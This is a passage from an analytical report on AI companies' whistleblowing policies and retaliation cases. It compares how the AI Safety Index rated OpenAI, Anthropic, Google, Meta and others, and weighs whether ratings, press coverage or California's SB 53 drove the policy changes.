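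Meta argues that Wynn-Williams signed the agreement voluntarily and has to abide by it, the Future of Life Institute reported in the winter edition. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, accused Meta of trying to "silence and punish" Wynn-Williams. Haigh's description of Meta's motives is an allegation, but the ruling and Meta's decision to seek it are matters of record. Meta claimed that Wynn-Williams had broken a contract, so the ruling doesn't show that anything in the book is false.

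The National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, had also ruled earlier that some of Meta's non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses were illegal.

An AI researcher who had signed an agreement like Wynn-Williams's would have good reason to think that Meta might enforce it, whatever the company's whistleblowing policy promised about good faith. Her case is still imperfect evidence of how Meta would treat a researcher who reported a dangerous model, because she worked on public policy and the dispute was over her memoir.

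The policy quality score reflects this problem only slightly. Meta gets a 0 on the item about exceptions to NDAs and non-disparagement agreements, and a 0 for protecting disclosures to the media. A perfect exception for safety concerns would raise its score only from 4.7 to 5.0. The reviewers gave the matter more weight. They called Meta's policy scores reasonable but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement", and Meta got a D+ for governance. Their judgment seems more accurate than the 4.7, because a good hotline does little to help a former employee who risks $50,000 each time she speaks.

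### The cases at OpenAI and Google

The evidence against OpenAI and Google is less clear. OpenAI fired executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, after she opposed a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination. The Future of Life Institute cites a press report but no ruling on whether her opposition played any part. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't settle the question, because an executive can oppose a product and also commit misconduct.

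The reviewers nevertheless cited the dismissal when they said that OpenAI's record did not match its policy. The dismissal may have lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+ to a C, since the Institute had not changed its account of OpenAI's legal structure since the winter edition. If so, the reviewers relied heavily on a case in which nobody had established the motive.

Google has the longest list of named cases in the 2026 edition, and none of them includes a finding against the company:

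| Person | Allegation | Google's account | Outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI engineer at DeepMind, of Palestinian heritage | Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military AI work for Israel | Disputes his account and denies firing him for his opinions | Claim before a UK employment tribunal |
| Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee in the UK | Google retaliated and made her redundant after she reported a manager's sexual remarks to clients and display of a nude photograph | Denies retaliation and says that the redundancy was part of a normal restructuring | A judge dismissed all three of her claims, including the whistleblowing claim |
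| William Huesman, a former director at Google Cloud | His supervisor blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct, including intoxication at work | No response to a request for comment | Complaint filed in a Florida federal court in November 2025 |

Woodall's case should count for very little against Google now that she has lost. The manager she reported was later sacked for gross misconduct. Only the engineer's case concerns AI, and it is about the military use of Google's technology, not about reporting a safety failure inside the company.

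An older but closer case is that of Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineering manager whom Google fired in March 2022 after he challenged a company paper on using AI to design chips. He alleged that Google retaliated against him for refusing to help misrepresent its technology. Google called the allegations "academic disputes" and defended the paper. In July 2023 a California judge refused to dismiss his claims but didn't decide whether they were true.

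The entries cover all of Google, not just DeepMind. A very large company will have more employment disputes than a small one that treats people equally well, and the Institute doesn't adjust for size, so comparing companies by their number of cases would be unfair to Google. The reviewers didn't grade by counting cases, but they cited "retaliation complaints" as one reason for thinking that DeepMind's conduct fell short of its policy.

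### When no case is known

The Institute found no reported retaliation, leaks or disputes over NDAs at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought this left "not much to evaluate", while others thought it was worth recognising. All three companies got an F for governance in 2026, so having no reported incidents evidently didn't make up for having no published policy.

Alibaba Cloud did slightly better, with a D-, despite a serious case at its parent company. According to the Future of Life Institute, an employee there had complained internally that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her. The company ignored her complaints, and in August 2021 she made the accusation public. Alibaba fired the manager, but that November it also fired her, saying she had spread false information. It dismissed ten other employees who had publicised the case. Alibaba's code of ethics prohibits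 retaliation, which earned the company a few points on the policy score. The case also predates the 24 months that the Institute asks reviewers to emphasise.

In summer 2025 the reviewers were more lenient with companies they knew little about. DeepSeek got a D+ with a policy score of 0 and no recorded incidents, ahead of Google's D and Meta's D-. In their comments, the reviewers said they marked Google and Meta down for lobbying and past retaliation. But it is hard to believe that DeepSeek's employees were better protected, since the company had no whistleblowing policy that outsiders could find.

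A clean record is stronger evidence that a company doesn't retaliate against whistleblowers when retaliation would be more likely to become public. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company retaliates. Hearing of no cases should lower that estimate to about 29% if the press would discover retaliation 60% of the time, but only to about 47% if the press would discover it 10% of the time.

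These numbers are made up, but the difference is probably real. The Future of Life Institute notes that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, so employees of DeepSeek and Z.ai have an extra reason to keep quiet. Anthropic also has no known incidents since the summer of 2025, and American reporters follow the company closely. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence that no incidents occurred at Anthropic than at DeepSeek, though a confidentially settled dispute would look the same from outside.

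## How the companies responded, and what else pushed them

Only two of the nine companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published its first version in October 2024, two months before the first AI Safety Index, and Anthropic followed in December 2025. Most of what outsiders know about the policies at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI comes from those companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey.

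### OpenAI's policy before and after the revision

OpenAI's three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) asked staff to report violations of law or company policy to a manager, HR, the legal team or an anonymous hotline. OpenAI treated a concern about AI safety as a report of misconduct only if it involved a violation. It treated other concerns as disagreements about business decisions and referred them to the team responsible for the subject, which could be the team the employee was concerned about.

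OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, has a separate category for AI safety concerns. An employee can now report any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, third parties or society, without showing that anyone broke a rule. Examples include breaches of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's safety framework), gaps in testing, and risks from new capabilities. For internal reports, the policy covers the dangerous but lawful conduct that California's older whistleblower law left out.

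OpenAI handles safety concerns much less formally than misconduct. Someone who reports misconduct can expect an acknowledgement within two business days, an investigation, and an update within 30 days. In some cases, including retaliation and harassment, the company may also follow up 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask about retaliation. The procedure for safety concerns includes none of these steps. The compliance team consults experts and either concludes that the right people are already dealing with the matter or escalates it, possibly as far as a board committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline.

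The raters seem to have missed this difference. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also lists the new timelines among the major improvements. The timelines are an improvement for someone reporting fraud, but OpenAI makes no such commitment to an engineer who reports a dangerous model, unless the danger also involves a violation that counts as misconduct.

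The revised policy makes it clearer that staff can go to the authorities, such as Congress or the California Attorney General's hotline, without telling OpenAI first. In 2024, anonymous whistleblowers had alleged to the SEC that staff needed the company's consent to do so.

OpenAI is much less accommodating about journalists. It lists unauthorised media leaks as an example of misconduct. Only an appendix for the European Union mentions that the law may protect public disclosure, in limited circumstances such as imminent danger to the public. The same appendix extends protection to former employees, whom the main text doesn't list. Former employees of a large OpenAI office in Europe may therefore be better protected than those of the San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI (2026) added, when announcing the revision, that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal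 trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

The revision also dropped a useful rule from 2024 that forbade OpenAI staff to try to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously. The new text instead gives a technical assurance that the company can't use the hotline's metadata to identify people, but a manager could still guess a report's author from its contents. However, according to the new text, OpenAI can exchange messages with anonymous reporters through the hotline, so the Institute's score of 0 for anonymous two-way reporting looks like a mistake.

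By AIWI's count, the revision addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations at least in part. AIWI still found no way to appeal and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The Institute later gave OpenAI a 10 for having such a separate process, perhaps because OpenAI had selected "board member or board committee" in the survey as a place to send reports. The policy's list of contacts doesn't include the board.

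### Anthropic's narrower policy

In July 2024, two months after Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, as the Future of Life Institute recorded. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy 17 months later.

The main limitation of Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy is that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial for this reason. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy covers violations of law, company policies and company standards, but it hasn't published it.

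The public policy is therefore only as broad as the framework. In version 3.0 of the framework, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development. If it now continues development where it would once have had to pause, an employee may have no breach to report, however dangerous the decision seems.

Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, and reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. The officer is in charge of the framework, so he received reports about failures in his own area. Sending reports about the officer to the president helps, but less than sending them to the board, which was the arrangement the Institute recorded in 2024. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, adding reporting channels and an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. The informal route could be quite useful, since people who notice a problem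 often aren't sure that it breaks a rule.

The two current policies compare as follows. The entries on Anthropic's deadlines, disclosures and contracts follow the Institute's ratings.

| | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Breaches of the safety framework |
| Anonymous channel | Yes | Yes |
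| Deadlines for replying | For misconduct only | None found |
| Reports to authorities | Protected | Protected |
| Disclosure to the media | Possible protection in the EU only | No protection found |
| Exceptions to NDAs and non-disparagement agreements | Rated 7 out of 10 | Rated 9 out of 10 |

OpenAI's published policy is more useful than Anthropic's for an employee whose concern doesn't fit a written rule. Anthropic may do as well or better once its unpublished policy is included, but outsiders can't check that.

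### Who answered the survey, and what they disclosed

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), three of seven companies answered the survey in summer 2025: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that winter, bringing the total to five of eight. In summer 2026 the total was five of nine, as Meta answered for the first time and xAI stopped.

The Institute learned less about whistleblowing than those totals suggest. Z.ai declined to answer the whistleblowing questions in winter 2025. In 2026 it ticked "no changes since last year", although it had no earlier answers to carry over. Google ticked the same box. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave new answers about whistleblowing in 2026.

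In answers the Future of Life Institute published from winter 2025, Google described the most generous system of any company. It said it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that whistleblowers can go to the board or regulators if it misses a deadline. The Institute's 2026 ratings don't reflect these answers. The Institute gave Google a 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and didn't explain why. Google also described its policy as public, but the link led only to its code of conduct.

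There is some reason to doubt this favorable view of Google. AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* cites a comparison of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked among the bottom three. That comparison may have used different criteria or an older policy. The question would be easy to settle if Google published its policy.

xAI's answers were much less flattering to the company. It told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covered only violations of law, set no timelines, named no specific forms of retaliation, and had no technical measures to protect anonymous reporters. An employee worried about a dangerous but lawful model would have got nothing from it.

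In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies with unpublished policies why they keep them private. Meta answered only that its staff can read the policy and outsiders can read a summary, which doesn't explain why the rest is private.

The most revealing question was about contract clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI answered that it has such clauses, but that they limit only public disclosure. It explained that its confidentiality clauses exempt reports made internally or to regulators, and that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in agreements where the company makes the same promise. Google had chosen the same option in winter 2025, without explanation.

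The only other answer in 2026 was a plain no. It probably came from Anthropic, which gave that answer the previous winter and gets a 9 for contract exceptions, while Meta gets a 0. If so, Meta left the question blank. That would not be surprising, since Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams.

Anthropic's "no" is probably too strong. The question also covered confidentiality clauses, and it is hard to believe that a company with valuable trade secrets doesn't require its staff to keep them. The Institute also found no protection at Anthropic for people who go to the media. Someone who published internal evidence of a danger would probably run a legal risk at either company, and OpenAI's longer answer is more informative about that risk.

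OpenAI also objected to a question about which forms of retaliation its policy explicitly forbids. It replied, "notwithstanding the way this question is worded", that the law already treats dismissal, demotion and pay cuts as retaliation. That is a fair legal point, but an explicit list still helps an employee who doesn't know the law. OpenAI's revised policy does give examples, including demotion and deliberate isolation.

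### The campaign for published policies

AIWI, formerly OAISIS, launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. Its minimum demand, Level 1, is that companies publish their whistleblowing policies. Level 2 is evidence of how the system works in practice, such as how many reports a company receives, how satisfied the whistleblowers are, and what share of them later leave.

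AIWI argues that publishing a whistleblowing policy has no downside for a company, because the policy contains procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets. Companies such as Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML already publish theirs. The argument seems right for Level 1. Level 2 is more demanding, because the numbers could embarrass a company or be misread. For example, few reports might mean that little is wrong or that nobody trusts the hotline.

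Staff can also read a public policy without anyone noticing. One employee told AIWI that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about [the company's procedures] directly". A former insider at one company said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing.

Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, said that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their whistleblowing policies.

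The campaign and the Index are not independent sources of pressure. AIWI supported the Institute's research on policy quality, the campaign page cites the Index, and AIWI used Index data when it evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy. If a company published its policy because of one of them, it would be hard to tell which.

### The new laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it forbids retaliation against a covered employee who tells the authorities that the developer has broken the Act, or that a catastrophic risk from its work poses a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The second protection fills much of the gap in the older law. A tester who told the government about a model that helps people make biological weapons could now be protected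 even if releasing the model was legal.

The Act also requires an internal channel for covered employees to report these things anonymously, with monthly updates on the investigation. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's revised policy to these updates or to the annual notice of rights that the Act requires. OpenAI may do both in practice, but its policy is least specific about timing for safety concerns, the law's main subject.

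Transformer reported that SB 53 covers fewer kinds of worker than SB 1047, the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and sets a higher threshold for what counts as a protected disclosure. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Illinois's SB 315 matches SB 53's provisions on retaliation and anonymous reporting.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI comes closer to calling for companies to publish their whistleblower policies. Measure 8.3 lists examples of a healthy risk culture, including telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance on the company's website.

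The companies' lobbying on whistleblower legislation was mixed. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) names whistleblower protection among the things that law, SB 53, gets right. Anthropic had criticised the whistleblower provisions of an earlier bill, SB 1047, even in its letter supporting that bill. Meta and xAI took no public position on SB 53. TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, opposed it, arguing that its disclosure and reporting requirements could expose trade secrets, according to the Future of Life Institute. No individual AI company openly opposed SB 53, though companies can let their trade groups argue unpopular positions for them.

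### Whether the ratings caused the changes

The order of events rules out some explanations and makes others more likely.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | OpenAI opens its anonymous hotline; AI Lab Watch launches |
| May to July 2024 | Press reports on OpenAI's exit agreements and the SEC complaint |
| July 2024 | Anthropic gives up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements |
| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes its policy |
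| December 2024 | First AI Safety Index |
| July 2025 | The Index recommends that Anthropic publish its policy; AIWI's campaign begins |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes its policy; the winter Index appears |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect; OpenAI publishes its revised policy |

Months of hostile press coverage, a complaint to the SEC and a letter from a senator explain the changes of 2024 much better than outside ratings do. The Index didn't exist yet. AI Lab Watch already gave points for whistleblower policies, but it was an unfunded website run by one man.

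Anthropic's publication is the company response most likely to have resulted from the Index. The Future of Life Institute recommended it in July 2025, and later that year Anthropic told the Institute that "we expect to share more publicly in the near future". The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, so Anthropic was already planning to publish before the winter grades came out. By then, however, AIWI's campaign had also begun and Newsom had signed SB 53.

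AIWI's claim that Anthropic was the first to publish "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure" is only partly right. No law required Anthropic to publish its policy, and it already had a procedure for reporting breaches of its framework. But SB 53 was about to take effect, and Anthropic published its plan for complying with the law in the same month as the policy. A company already reviewing its reporting rules for a new law can publish them with little extra work.

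The law's influence on OpenAI's revision is easier to see. OpenAI published it eleven days after SB 53 took effect, and the text names the Act and links to the Attorney General's whistleblower page. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way when AIWI's feedback arrived, and its announcement mentions neither AIWI nor the Index. Competition may also have played a part. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* presented the revision as outdoing Anthropic, a rival that had published its own policy only weeks earlier.

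Meta's wording is the strongest evidence of SB 53's influence. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that its planned procedure would cover catastrophic risks that create a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The same phrase appears in SB 53, and Meta is very unlikely to have arrived at it independently.

The Index's clearest effect was that companies answered its questions. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. Without the survey, Google's account of its deadlines might never have become public. But answering a survey takes little effort and doesn't by itself make any employee safer.

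DeepSeek and Z.ai offer a rough test of how ratings affect companies without the other pressures. Both are based in China, far from the American press and California's legislature. The Institute told both to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy in winter 2025 and repeated the advice in summer 2026, when it still found no public policy at either. Two companies are a small sample, and Chinese firms may care less about an American nonprofit's grades than Anthropic does. California's law doesn't guarantee publication either, since Google, Meta and xAI still keep their policies private. Ratings may also have had private influence that the dates don't show, for example if employees used a bad grade to argue for changes inside a company.
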